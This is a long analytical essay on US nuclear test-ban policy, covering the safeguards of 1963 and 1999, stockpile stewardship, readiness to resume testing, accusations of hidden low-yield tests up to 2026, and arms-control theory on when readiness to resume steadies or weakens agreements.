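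The diplomatic notes of 1975 show that the United States could complain repeatedly about Soviet explosions without any consequence. In January it told Moscow about debris collected outside Soviet borders, according to *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Moscow replied in March that it was taking measures, but Washington found that the reply lacked "adequate reassurance", according to *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. By the end of the year there had been three more such explosions. *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State to the Embassy* called them "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty and mentioned 19 earlier explosions about which the United States had complained.

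Of the three obstacles the Chiefs had predicted, expert disagreement was the least important here, because American officials were sure that debris had crossed the border. Public proof was harder. In 1987 they openly accused the Soviet Union but refused to give details of the fallout, because doing so would have revealed how they had gathered the intelligence. The lack of military harm probably mattered most. The tests were legal apart from the leak, and the leak gave Soviet designers no advantage. Withdrawing over the small amount of fallout that escaped would have ended a treaty that kept nearly all Soviet fallout out of the air.

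Quiet protest may have been the right response to venting from underground tests, but it also made both governments used to tolerating breaches of the treaty's text. If the Soviet Union had used a leaking test to hide something more useful, the United States would have had to abandon a long habit of tolerance before it could respond.

### China, France and the American helicopters

China gave the United States the most obvious occasion to use Article IV when it exploded its first nuclear bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964, about a year after the treaty came into force. The Americans had wanted a withdrawal clause partly with China in mind, and they could easily have described a Chinese bomb as an extraordinary event. President Johnson and Rusk responded by calling on China to sign the treaty.

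The United States had little to gain by leaving the treaty. American atmospheric tests would not have stopped Chinese ones, and they would have freed the Soviet Union to resume its own. In 1976 fallout from a Chinese test reached the United States, and when the State Department brought this up, a Chinese diplomat replied that "the U.S. side has no credentials to raise this question".

In 1972 the Pentagon proposed collecting data on weapons effects from French tests in the Pacific. The treaty forbids its parties to participate in atmospheric tests anywhere, and the State Department argued that such close observation might amount to participation. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, overruled the department. The next year officials approved a plan to use helicopters to send radar signals through the mushroom cloud to obtain data for missile defence.

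This gave the Pentagon some of the information it had hoped to get by resuming atmospheric tests under Safeguard C, while the United States stayed in the treaty. It also gave Washington its own secret to protect when it complained about Soviet compliance.

### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 a ten-year-old Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. It looked like a small nuclear explosion, but no country had announced a test. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa. Both had joined the treaty, so a test by either would have violated it.

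Aircraft searched for debris and found none. President Carter's science adviser convened a panel under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel noticed that the satellite's two light sensors disagreed in a way they had not for known explosions. In 1980 it concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear, and that a small meteoroid hitting the satellite might have caused it. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, and many specialists still believe it was a test, most likely an Israeli one.

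The National Security Archive raises the possibility that the 1979 flash was Israel's single test. A 1964 intelligence estimate makes this more plausible. The American committee behind it considered at least one test "mandatory" for a new nuclear state and expected a good chance of success on the first attempt.

The experts disagreed, so the evidence was too weak to overcome even the first of the Chiefs' obstacles. Carter also had strong political reasons not to press the question. He had brokered the peace treaty that Israel and Egypt signed in March 1979, and accusing Israel would have put his government in conflict with a close partner. He wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested, but his government never publicly accused it.

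The United States had taken its test aircraft out of service three years earlier, but even a fully equipped test organisation would not have helped Carter much in this case. Safeguard C was a response to a Soviet lead, and new American atmospheric tests would not have undone an Israeli or South African test.

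## Readiness to resume underground tests since 1992

While the United States was testing underground in Nevada, the tests kept its crews in practice without a readiness plan, and Safeguard C had to cover only readiness to resume atmospheric tests. In 1992 the United States stopped testing underground as well.

Pressure for a halt to testing began in Kazakhstan, where a protest movement persuaded Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk site. In October 1991 the Soviet Union announced a one-year moratorium. According to the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for a full test ban, American activists then pressed members of both parties in Congress to match it. The last American test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992, days before President Bush signed a nine-month moratorium. Bush vowed to have it rescinded the next year but lost the election to Bill Clinton, who extended it in July 1993,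 and no later president has ended it.

As in 1958, no treaty required the United States to stop. This time, though, the government paid for a substitute for testing.

### Stockpile stewardship

Congress set up the stockpile stewardship program in 1993. According to Medalia, it appropriated $68.9 billion for the program for fiscal years 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year, unadjusted for inflation. On average, Congress appropriated slightly more than the executive branch had requested.

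Each year technicians take some warheads from the stockpile, dismantle them and look for signs of ageing, especially in the plutonium. A large X-ray machine at Los Alamos photographs mock warheads, made with a stand-in metal, as explosives crush them. In a tunnel in Nevada, scientists compress real plutonium with explosives in "subcritical" experiments, which never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Designers then combine the results with data from old nuclear tests in computer models of a complete weapon. The directors of the weapons laboratories write to the government each year about whether any warhead needs a nuclear test. No director had asked for one in 24 years of letters, according to *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020), a study of test readiness by an Air Force officer on a fellowship at Los Alamos.

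Joseph Martz, a senior scientist at the laboratory, told Steeves that losing the ability to test had in some ways improved understanding. He called testing "the world's biggest shortcut", because a designer who could explode a weapon did not need to know every detail of how it worked.

Repairs need more caution than before. Barry Hannah, a Navy official who led the group extending the life of the W76 submarine warhead, told Medalia that the group had kept as close as possible to the original design because small differences might change how the weapon performed. Where the engineers did not fully understand an old manufacturing process, they copied it as exactly as they could. They also needed considerable effort to revive production of a material known as Fogbank.

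Stewardship gave weapon designers some of what Safeguard A had given them, including difficult problems, new machines and an annual deadline. It did much less for the people who drilled shafts, lowered devices and kept radioactive gas underground. The subcritical experiments trained measurement specialists and some field crews, but nobody had to contain a nuclear explosion. Every letter stating that no test was needed also made it harder to justify spending on the ability to conduct one.

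### Six safeguards for a full ban

In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would support a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, on six conditions. He repeated them almost unchanged in 1997, when he sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate. Senate Democrats rewrote them as formal conditions in 1999.

| Safeguards of 1963 | Safeguards of 1997 and 1999 |
|---|---|
| A: underground testing | stockpile stewardship, with a broad range of experiments |
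| B: strong laboratories | nearly the same wording |
| C: prompt resumption of atmospheric tests | a "basic capability" to resume any tests the new treaty banned |
| D: monitoring and intelligence | separate safeguards for monitoring research and for intelligence |
| none | a procedure for leaving the treaty if confidence in the warheads failed |

The 1997 safeguards added a procedure for withdrawing from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy would tell the president if they could no longer certify, with high confidence, the safety or reliability of a weapon type they considered critical. The president, in consultation with Congress, "would be prepared to withdraw" and test.

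Under the 1999 version, the two secretaries would have to certify by 31 December each year that the stockpile was safe and reliable, after hearing from the laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces. The president would then have 30 days to forward the certificate to Congress. If the secretaries could not certify the stockpile, they would have to say in writing whether testing was necessary and include any minority views. If the president then decided that testing was necessary, he would have to consult the Senate promptly and withdraw from the treaty. The United States would also state in advance that a loss of confidence in its warheads counted as one of the "extraordinary events" required for withdrawal.

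In 1963 nobody had set out how a president would decide whether to leave the treaty. The 1999 procedure would have required officials to consider every year whether tests were necessary and to record their disagreements in writing, which would have made a serious warning hard for a president to ignore. The president would still have made the final decision, because he would have had to withdraw only after deciding that tests were necessary.

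The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted Safeguard C partly in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The new procedure instead addressed faults in American warheads, and it set out no comparable steps for a president who suspected another country of cheating.

### Agreement on safeguards, defeat for the treaty

Senator Joseph Biden presented the 1999 conditions on behalf of the Democratic leader. He said that conditions in a resolution of ratification could bind later presidents, while Clinton's safeguards were only statements of policy and could not. Such conditions were a much firmer promise than the one Dirksen had obtained from Kennedy.

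The treaty's opponents did not object to the safeguards package. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and helped lead the opposition, told the Senate, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate adopted the safeguards by unanimous consent. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had testified that the Chiefs supported the treaty with the safeguards package. The Senate then rejected the treaty, which received 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 senators against and one voting "present".

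Helms could accept the safeguards because they settled none of his side's objections. The Arms Control Association describes a brief and highly partisan debate about whether stewardship could replace testing and whether the unfinished monitoring network would detect cheating. In 1963 the Senate had accepted the loss of atmospheric tests in return for underground ones, which were real nuclear explosions. In 1999 it was asked to accept the loss of all tests in return for the stewardship programme, which was six years old and still unproven. More money for laboratories could not satisfy a senator who believed that only an explosion could show whether a warhead worked.

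The general wording also made the safeguards easy to agree to. Medalia observes that most senators probably favoured good intelligence and well-maintained weapons anyway, so they could vote for the safeguards without becoming more willing to support the treaty. He thinks a future bargain would depend on specific measures to carry out the safeguards, and on what the last few undecided senators asked for. But the treaty fell 19 votes short in 1999, with all but four Republicans opposed, so a better package of safeguards might have changed a few votes but hardly enough to pass it.

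The new safeguards lapsed with the resolution that contained them. That left the Senate's 1990 declaration. Steeves regards it as legally binding, but since 1992 the United States has not conducted the underground tests the declaration calls for.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not come into force because 44 named states must ratify it, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not. Countries that have signed it are still obliged not to defeat its purpose, and American governments of both parties continued to observe its ban on any nuclear yield.

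### How long a test would take

On 3 November 1993, a month after a Chinese nuclear test, Clinton signed directive PDD-15, which required the Department of Energy to be able to conduct a nuclear test within two to three years. A decade later the Senate voted 98 to 1 for a defence bill that required the department to cut this to 18 months. In 2020, Steeves still treated two to three years as the requirement.

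The figures are hard to compare because they refer to different kinds of test. A demonstration only has to show other governments that the United States will explode a weapon, so a crew could lower a stockpile warhead into an existing hole with few or no instruments. Steeves also considers having a B-2 bomber drop a bomb over the open ocean, but he thinks political obstacles and the lack of a suitable site would probably rule it out. Such a drop could also force the United States to leave the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

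An instrumented test has to measure how the weapon performed, so its detectors must capture events lasting fractions of a microsecond. The detectors' cables must also not let radioactive gas escape to the surface. Testing a new design would take even longer, since the laboratories would first have to build the device and might need to drill a special hole.

| Source of the figure | Kind of test | Readiness time |
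|---|---|---|
| Planners' estimate, May 1961 | a few simple or low-yield underground shots | 1 to 3 months |
| Clinton's directive, 1993 | unspecified | 2 to 3 years |
| Senate defence bill for fiscal 2004 | unspecified | 18 months |
| Arms Control Association, December 2025 | underground demonstration | at least 18 months |
| Arms Control Association, December 2025 | instrumented test of several kilotons | up to 36 months or more |

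The association expects an instrumented test to cost several hundred million dollars. A president who had doubts about a warhead, the situation covered by the 1999 trigger, would need this slower kind of test, because designers would learn very little from a demonstration. The treaty's six-month notice period would run out long before either kind was ready.

### What Steeves found

Steeves interviewed current and retired test staff at Los Alamos to find out whether the United States could meet its own deadline for resuming underground tests. Most of what they told him was discouraging.

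Nevada had 33 pre-drilled holes that could be used if they were still open and stable. But the large crane that had lowered test equipment into such holes had been sent for salvage, and the ropes and pipes needed testing before they could be used with a bomb. The remaining instrument racks were of limited use because engineers had built each one for a particular test. The special gas-blocking cables had been in the desert for almost 30 years, and no manufacturer made replacements. The laboratories would also have to restart production of the grout and epoxy used to plug a shaft.

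The people were harder to replace. At the programme's peak, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos and another 7,000 in Nevada worked on tests. By 2020 only a fraction of that number did similar work, and many of those with direct experience had retired. Wendee Brunish, who had led the laboratory's containment group, expected the skill of designing a leak-proof test to be "almost non-existent" before long. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after warheads, divides test readiness into at least 15 specialised areas. The specialists in each area can practise separately, but a test requires them all to work together.

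Steeves considered the site the most serious obstacle. The Las Vegas area had 25,000 inhabitants in 1951, 700,000 in 1992 and 2.7 million by the time he wrote. He thought all but the very smallest tests in Nevada were now highly unlikely. Amchitka in Alaska, the site of the Cannikin test, was remote enough, but its facilities had decayed and it lay in a wildlife refuge. Safety and environmental rules had also multiplied since 1992, and nobody knew how long it would take to satisfy them.

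He concluded that resuming tests within two to three years would be a significant challenge, but he gave no figure of his own. He warned that the longer the country waited, the more it would be "reinventing testing rather than resuming it".

His witnesses had spent their careers testing, and he wanted more money for readiness, so his account deserves some skepticism. Several of the obstacles are political, and a determined president could remove them with the support of a frightened Congress. In 1961 the United States resumed testing faster than its planners had estimated, but its crews had been idle for less than three years. A president in the 2020s could waive a regulation, but replacing the retired containment experts would take much longer.

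Steeves proposed two options. The government could take an inventory, interview the last experienced testers, choose the least bad site in advance and pay for what was missing. Or it could drop the requirement, much as Ford had done for atmospheric tests. A later article, *Atomic Assurance*, also calls for renewed funding and argues that readiness is worth having whether or not the United States ever tests again.

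### Checking whether a safeguard is kept

By 2009, supporters and critics of the treaty disagreed about whether the government was honouring the safeguards. Supporters pointed to the $68.9 billion, the new machines and the yearly assessments. Critics quoted Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, who had warned of a "serious brain drain" among weapon designers and technicians. They could also point to the worldwide seismic network that helped to detect tests, because one of its main instruments had been out of production for ten years. A commission appointed by Congress found that funding for the safeguards had been inadequate in recent years.

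Medalia traces much of this disagreement to the wording. The safeguards did not specify how officials should carry them out, so nobody could measure progress. Numerical targets would help in some cases, such as how many warheads a factory can produce in a year, but they are much harder to set for a research programme, which has no end point and may turn up something unexpected.

One alternative, a fixed budget adjusted for inflation, would not account for changing needs or for the jump in costs when a warhead develops a fault. Spending $100 million also does not prove that the country got anything useful for it. But if officials may revise the standard whenever circumstances change, critics can fairly say there is no standard. Safeguard C is the best example, since its requirement shrank from being able to resume tests promptly to keeping a basic capability, and it then applied to different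 tests.

Medalia suggests a permanent monitoring office, perhaps in Congress's audit agency or the National Academy of Sciences, and annual testimony from laboratory directors and people who disagree with them. Testimony from outside critics would improve on the Joint Chiefs' secret reports of the 1970s.

Readiness time is a forecast that the government can confirm only by ordering a test, though it looks like a better measure than money because it is a single figure that matters in an emergency. To get most of the evidence without an explosion, Barry Hannah proposed that every year a crew prepare a shaft, build instruments and a dummy device, lower everything into place and fill the hole. This would preserve skills that he believed were disappearing and show what equipment the country needed to keep. He expected that if the United States ever had to test again, it would probably be in a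 hurry.

The laboratories already held smaller exercises fairly regularly, often with retired scientists as guides, but these exercises did not test the whole organisation. A Sandia scientist told Steeves that an athlete who trains only a fifth of his skills can't expect to perform fully on match day. Steeves's 2020 description of the equipment suggests that nobody had adopted Hannah's plan in full.

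The Pacific exercises of the 1960s are a good precedent for an annual rehearsal in Nevada, but officials cancelled them when money ran short. The Nevada rehearsal would be just as easy to cut unless Congress required it by law.

### Accusations of hidden tests

The moratorium has lasted, but governments now accuse each other of cheating with very small explosions. The dispute is about hydronuclear tests, in which the plutonium starts a self-sustaining chain reaction but releases very little energy, usually less than the conventional explosives around it. The United States ran a series of these tests at Los Alamos in early 1960, during its first moratorium, to make sure that certain warheads could not explode by accident. In 1995 the Clinton administration insisted that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, then being negotiated, ban them too.

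In May 2019 General Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard. When a reporter asked whether Russia was conducting tests that produced a nuclear yield, he said only that it had the capability. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called the charge "a crude provocation". More recently the United States has alleged that China conducted an undeclared test near its Lop Nur site in June 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race*.

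Such charges are difficult to prove or refute from a distance. The treaty's monitoring system is more than 90 percent complete, but it may miss a very small explosion, or one muffled in a large cavity, Latter's 1959 method known as decoupling. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences judged that tests below about ten tons would probably escape detection, and that a country could in some circumstances hide a test as large as one or two kilotons.

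Sources also disagree about how much a country would gain by cheating. The Arms Control Association argues that very small tests offer experienced nuclear powers nothing of military importance. But a retired Los Alamos tester told Steeves that a small increase in yield can make a test much more useful, and Steeves wanted the three powers to consider allowing a few small tests under agreed rules. The association may be right about yields below a ton, but the Academy thought that an experienced country could partly develop new thermonuclear primaries with hidden tests at the upper end of the range. The seriousness of an alleged test therefore depends on its yield, which decoupling makes hard to estimate.

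### Trump's instruction and what followed

On 30 October 2025, hours before he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said in a television interview recorded the next day that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing.

It was not clear what the president had ordered. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, conducts nuclear tests. Some people thought he meant missile tests. Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, suggested on 2 November that the president meant "non-critical" tests, probably the subcritical experiments that the laboratories already carried out. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, had told senators earlier that year that he would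 not advise a return to testing. Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to prevent one.

Nearly a year later, in October 2026, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests.

American test readiness did not fit the problem Trump described. If Russia and China were conducting hydronuclear tests, the equal response would have been a hydronuclear test, which the Arms Control Association says would require costly changes to the underground laboratory in Nevada. A full demonstration would have been a much larger step, at least 18 months away. In May 2020, officials in Trump's first administration had discussed a "rapid test" to pressure Russia and China in arms talks, but a test that far off gives little leverage.

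Resuming tests might also have helped rivals more than the United States, which has 1,030 tests to learn from, compared with China's 45. The experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

The most visible American action since then has been an attempt to improve detection, the subject of Safeguard D in 1963. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives in a large cavity about 1,000 feet underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) described the experiment as non-nuclear and said it would help the country detect low-yield nuclear explosions. Newsbomb's *ΗΠΑ* reported that the agency had added radioactive tracers to the explosives and surrounded the site with seismographs and other sensors to learn what a decoupled test looks like from outside. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear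 Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connected the experiment with the allegations against China.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, but said it would not test as long as the United States did not. Khrushchev had made much the same promise during the first moratorium. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, repeated that Moscow would answer an American test with proportionate measures. Ulyanov urged the nuclear powers to keep their moratoria, but thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

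Russia has continued to cooperate on monitoring. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that the 32 monitoring facilities in Russia were still supplying data. Russian experts were also taking part in a large rehearsal of on-site inspections in Namibia.

China has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but not ratified it, and has had a declared moratorium on nuclear tests since 1996. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls their language on the subject modest and non-committal.

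Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* recommends that the three countries open their test sites to one another and explain what they think their moratoria forbid. The Arms Control Association suggests placing neutron detectors beside the experiments, which could show whether a self-sustaining chain reaction had taken place. The three governments could agree to this before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes into force.

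## When readiness to resume steadies an agreement and when it weakens it

The Joint Chiefs wanted Safeguard C largely because one moratorium had ended badly. Arms control theorists have offered more general arguments for and against readiness to resume, some of them while that moratorium still held. Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Harvard, and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. According to the Stimson Center, the book gave arms control three objectives: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to minimise the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of war if it comes. A state can pursue all three while staying ready to resume what it has stopped. By that standard, readiness is worth maintaining if it makes an agreement less likely to collapse, or a collapse less harmful, by enough to justify its cost.

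In 1960, Schelling explained why the prospect of resumption might hold an agreement together, in an essay later reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005). He considered the testing moratorium a genuine case of arms control, though nobody had signed anything, because each side would probably resume if the other did. He called this expectation the main sanction behind any arms control agreement. He also suggested that no one could yet rule out the moratorium lasting for some time, but it ended about a year later.

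The sanction is only as strong as each side's ability to carry it out. By the time the essay appeared, the United States had cut back its Pacific test organisation, so it would have responded slowly to a Soviet atmospheric test.

### Less to lose, and less to gain by cheating

A state that can resume quickly loses less if the other side breaks out, because it can soon start to catch up. This holds even if the other side knows nothing about the state's preparations. Readiness can also discourage a breakout, because a short lead is worth less than a long one, but only if the other side knows about the capacity to resume and believes the government would use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in August 1963 of the need to maintain both "the readiness and the determination" to resume, but did not claim that the safeguards would deter Moscow.

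The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a formal account of the temptation to cheat. In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. When the watching state relies on its own intelligence, an agreement can hold only if

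δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is what the cheater gains by arming successfully rather than being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward for compliance that the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating.

The model has no separate term for reversal capacity, but it helps explain why that capacity is so contentious. If the watching state can respond quickly, its rival gains less by arming, so G falls and the agreement becomes easier to sustain. But the same capacity also makes cheating more tempting for the watching state, which could arm faster and would already have paid part of the cost. Coe and Vaynman find that the faster and more reliably a state can arm, the more closely the other side must monitor it.

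They also conclude that if perfect monitoring were possible and gave neither side a military advantage, two states could make an agreement even if one could arm very quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slower state would see any violation at once and respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so signing would not have weakened it.

This would make readiness unnecessary only if an agreement left the slower state's ability to respond intact, and the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 did not. The United States easily detected the Soviet tests of 1961 but could not quickly resume atmospheric tests of its own. Even with perfect monitoring, a state may have to spend money on readiness to keep the ability to respond that it had before it signed.

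### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other side will defect from an agreement. It would lose 100 units from a defection if it were unready and 40 if it were ready, and it would have to give up 5 units to stay ready. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for 1963.

| Situation | Chance of defection | Loss if it happens | Cost of readiness | Expected total |
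|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unready | 20% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Ready, other side unaffected | 20% | 40 | 5 | 13 |
| Ready, other side deterred | 10% | 40 | 5 | 9 |
| Ready, other side alarmed | 37.5% | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Partly ready | 20% | 70 | 5 | 19 |
| Ready only on paper | 20% | 100 | 5 | 25 |

In the basic case, readiness is worthwhile because it lowers the expected loss from 20 to 13. It would stop being worthwhile if it alarmed the other side enough to raise the chance of defection above 37.5 percent, nearly double the original figure. If it has no effect on the other side, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of defection is above about 8 percent.

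Whether readiness is worth its cost depends heavily on how much it reduces the loss from a defection. With a 20 percent chance of defection, it has to cut the loss by more than 25. A capacity that cuts the loss only from 100 to 70 is barely worth its cost, and would not be if readiness itself raised the chance of defection to just over 21 percent. This small margin is a serious problem for a programme in decline, such as Safeguard C after the cuts of 1969.

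The calculation also assumes that the agreement will exist with or without readiness. If a legislature would reject an agreement without readiness, the government should compare 13 with the harm from having no agreement, which could be much higher than 20.

### Insurance that looks like preparation

Equipment for answering a breakout may alarm a rival because it is also useful for starting one. In his 1960 essay, Schelling warned that if the United States changed its forces to make surprise attack less attractive to both sides, the Russians might not understand its motives or the conditions on which it was acting. He suggested that a government first get its own reasons clear and explain its budget in the same terms at home. He also suggested that it choose actions that show their purpose. For example, bombers kept in the air for safety should fly routes that plainly protect them, not ones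 that would shorten a surprise attack.

Standing readiness is more useful to the side that responds to a breakout than to the side that starts one. A government planning a breakout chooses the date and can prepare for as long as it can keep the secret, as the Soviet Union did before September 1961, but a government taken by surprise has to use what it already has. A permanent, openly funded programme is therefore weak evidence of a plan to break out. But it could give such a plan good cover, because a rival used to seeing aircraft rehearse every year may not notice when they carry real bombs.

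Inspection could reduce this suspicion, but Coe and Vaynman show why a state may refuse it. Inspectors who can confirm that a site contains nothing forbidden may also learn how to attack it, and may see other secrets nearby. If the monitoring needed to reassure one side would give it too much of an advantage over the other, no agreement is possible.

Their most striking example is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept the experts needed to rebuild them and planned to do so once sanctions ended. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but analysts presumed that Iraq was hiding them because it had hidden such work before. Their suspicion had some basis, since Iraq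 did intend to resume, and it contributed to the invasion of 2003. Iraq's capacity to resume, which it was unwilling to let others inspect closely, did not protect it and probably made its position worse.

The trade-off is milder for some kinds of capacity. Factories that produce plutonium or enriched uranium are usually large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them by visiting a small number of sites. Turning the material into a weapon takes less space and time and can be disguised as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to many more military sites to be sure nobody was doing it. A standby programme that uses large, distinctive equipment at a few isolated sites should therefore cause less suspicion than one that consists mainly of people and plans.

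Inspection might also reveal that a state is less ready than it claims. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would expose military weaknesses. The United States would have had a similar reason to keep Soviet inspectors away from Safeguard C after the cuts of 1969. If Safeguard C was valuable partly because it made Moscow believe the United States could respond quickly, letting inspectors see the rocket launchers in storage on Johnston Atoll would have reduced that value.

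### Races to resume

Schelling's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) makes a strong case against relying on readiness. He asked what would happen if every state gave up its nuclear weapons but kept the knowledge of how to build them. The people, laboratories and materials for rearmament would remain. He compared this world to Switzerland, which in his view did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Describing a country's nuclear strength would require a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon.

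Schelling thought a world without nuclear weapons would be "a nervous world". At the start of a major war, each government would have to assume that the others were rearming, and would hurry to rearm first. The first to succeed might use its first few weapons against its enemy's nuclear facilities, demand that the enemy stop work and admit inspectors, or attack the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Former nuclear powers would therefore keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and prepare to strike each other's facilities, and any crisis could become a nuclear one.

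He allowed that readiness might sometimes help. Governments could deter rearmament by making clear that they would promptly match it. In a crisis they might even negotiate a "rearmament agreement", under which all sides would build small arsenals and use the inspection procedures already in place for disarmament. But he expected that the urge to strike first would dominate.

Schelling had a precedent for this fear in the mobilisation of 1914. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), he writes that railways and army reserves made the mobilisation hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. He writes that the worst confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win by moving first and will lose if it is slow.

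Readiness to resume was much safer under the test ban, because a side gained less by moving first. A few weeks' lead in atmospheric testing would have given the Soviet Union measurements, but turning them into new weapons would have taken much longer. The United States already had a large arsenal, and neither side had much reason to bomb the other's test sites in peacetime to prevent a series of tests.

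Schelling argued in 1960 that an arms race might be more violent if it started from a low level of arms, because a small advantage or a successful deception would matter more. He thought Americans responded complacently to the first Soviet satellite because they felt that existing forces were large enough to make any single Soviet achievement tolerable.

With more decisive technologies, where moving first brings a large advantage, two sides that are ready to resume are more likely to race, but a side that is unready also loses more if the other cheats. Both sides would be safer if they could resume only slowly. Neither could accept that without good evidence that the other was equally slow, which brings back the problem of inspection.

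The timing of preparations also matters. Strategists long debated how a state should handle urgent preparations in a crisis, as part of what Schelling calls crisis stability. Some argued that the preparations should be too discreet to alarm the enemy. Others wanted them to be so visible that the enemy could see when the state was not making them. Schelling thought the consensus was to keep sudden preparations to a minimum. On that reasoning, the Pacific exercises of 1964 to 1968, held every year whether or not there was a crisis, were better than the later plan to equip the programme only after an order to resume. That plan would have put the most visible preparations at the time when they were most likely to alarm an enemy.

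### The price of leaving

Research on treaty design suggests that the right to leave can make states more willing to join. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of a random sample of international agreements. Escape clauses, which let a party suspend an obligation while staying in the agreement, appeared in 19 percent. Only about 6 percent had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. She argues that details such as notice periods and approval requirements prevent parties from abusing these clauses.

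The economics of escape clauses is better developed for trade. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two governments that agree on a penalty for suspending their commitments, then repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how much pressure for protection they will face at home. An escape clause makes the initial agreement easier to reach because neither government has to fear being trapped. It also makes cooperation more durable because a government under pressure can accept the penalty for a temporary suspension instead of abandoning the agreement. But the penalty has to be moderate, because governments use the clause constantly if it is too light and leave the agreement after a severe shock if it is too heavy.

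The comparison with arms control has limits. A government that protects its steel industry for a year does not threaten its neighbour's survival, and the model is about pressure at home rather than fear of a rival. The Limited Test Ban Treaty also lacks an escape clause of this kind. The United States could not have suspended the treaty for one series of high-altitude tests. It would have had to withdraw, and the Soviet Union would then have had little reason to stay.

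Still, readiness did not undermine the treaty, partly because leaving remained moderately difficult. Safeguard C reduced the time and effort needed to resume testing, but withdrawal remained very difficult politically because a president would have had to abandon a popular treaty and answer for the fallout. The United States stayed in the treaty even after China's first atmospheric test in 1964. An agreement with few members and little public support would not have that protection, so the same technical readiness could make leaving too easy.

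Notice periods can supply part of the missing deterrent to withdrawal. If each side can resume within the notice period, a party that withdraws lawfully gains no lead, because the other side can be ready on the day the restriction ends. American readiness for the first air drops met this standard until the cuts of 1969.

States can also limit an agreement's duration. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a fixed term as insurance against events that nobody can foresee at signing. Fixed terms are common. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, reports that the typical agreement in its sample has an end date. A fixed term would give governments a regular occasion to decide whether readiness was still worth maintaining. But it would encourage them to prepare for the expiry date, as the Joint Chiefs wanted to do when they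 considered a three-year test ban in 1978.

### Sceptics and supporters at home

Readiness can also win over people who distrust an agreement. Medalia observes that debate over a treaty often changes few votes but bargaining often changes more, and safeguards give senators something to bargain over. Safeguards won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963, who had specific fears that the safeguards addressed, but did not win over the opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999.

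Medalia points out that opponents may bargain for safeguards so strong that the treaty's supporters no longer think it worth having. Many supporters of the 1996 treaty saw it as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and he expected some of them to dislike a package that committed the country to maintaining its weapons programme indefinitely. Each concession to sceptics may also give the other country more reason to doubt that the agreement was made in good faith.

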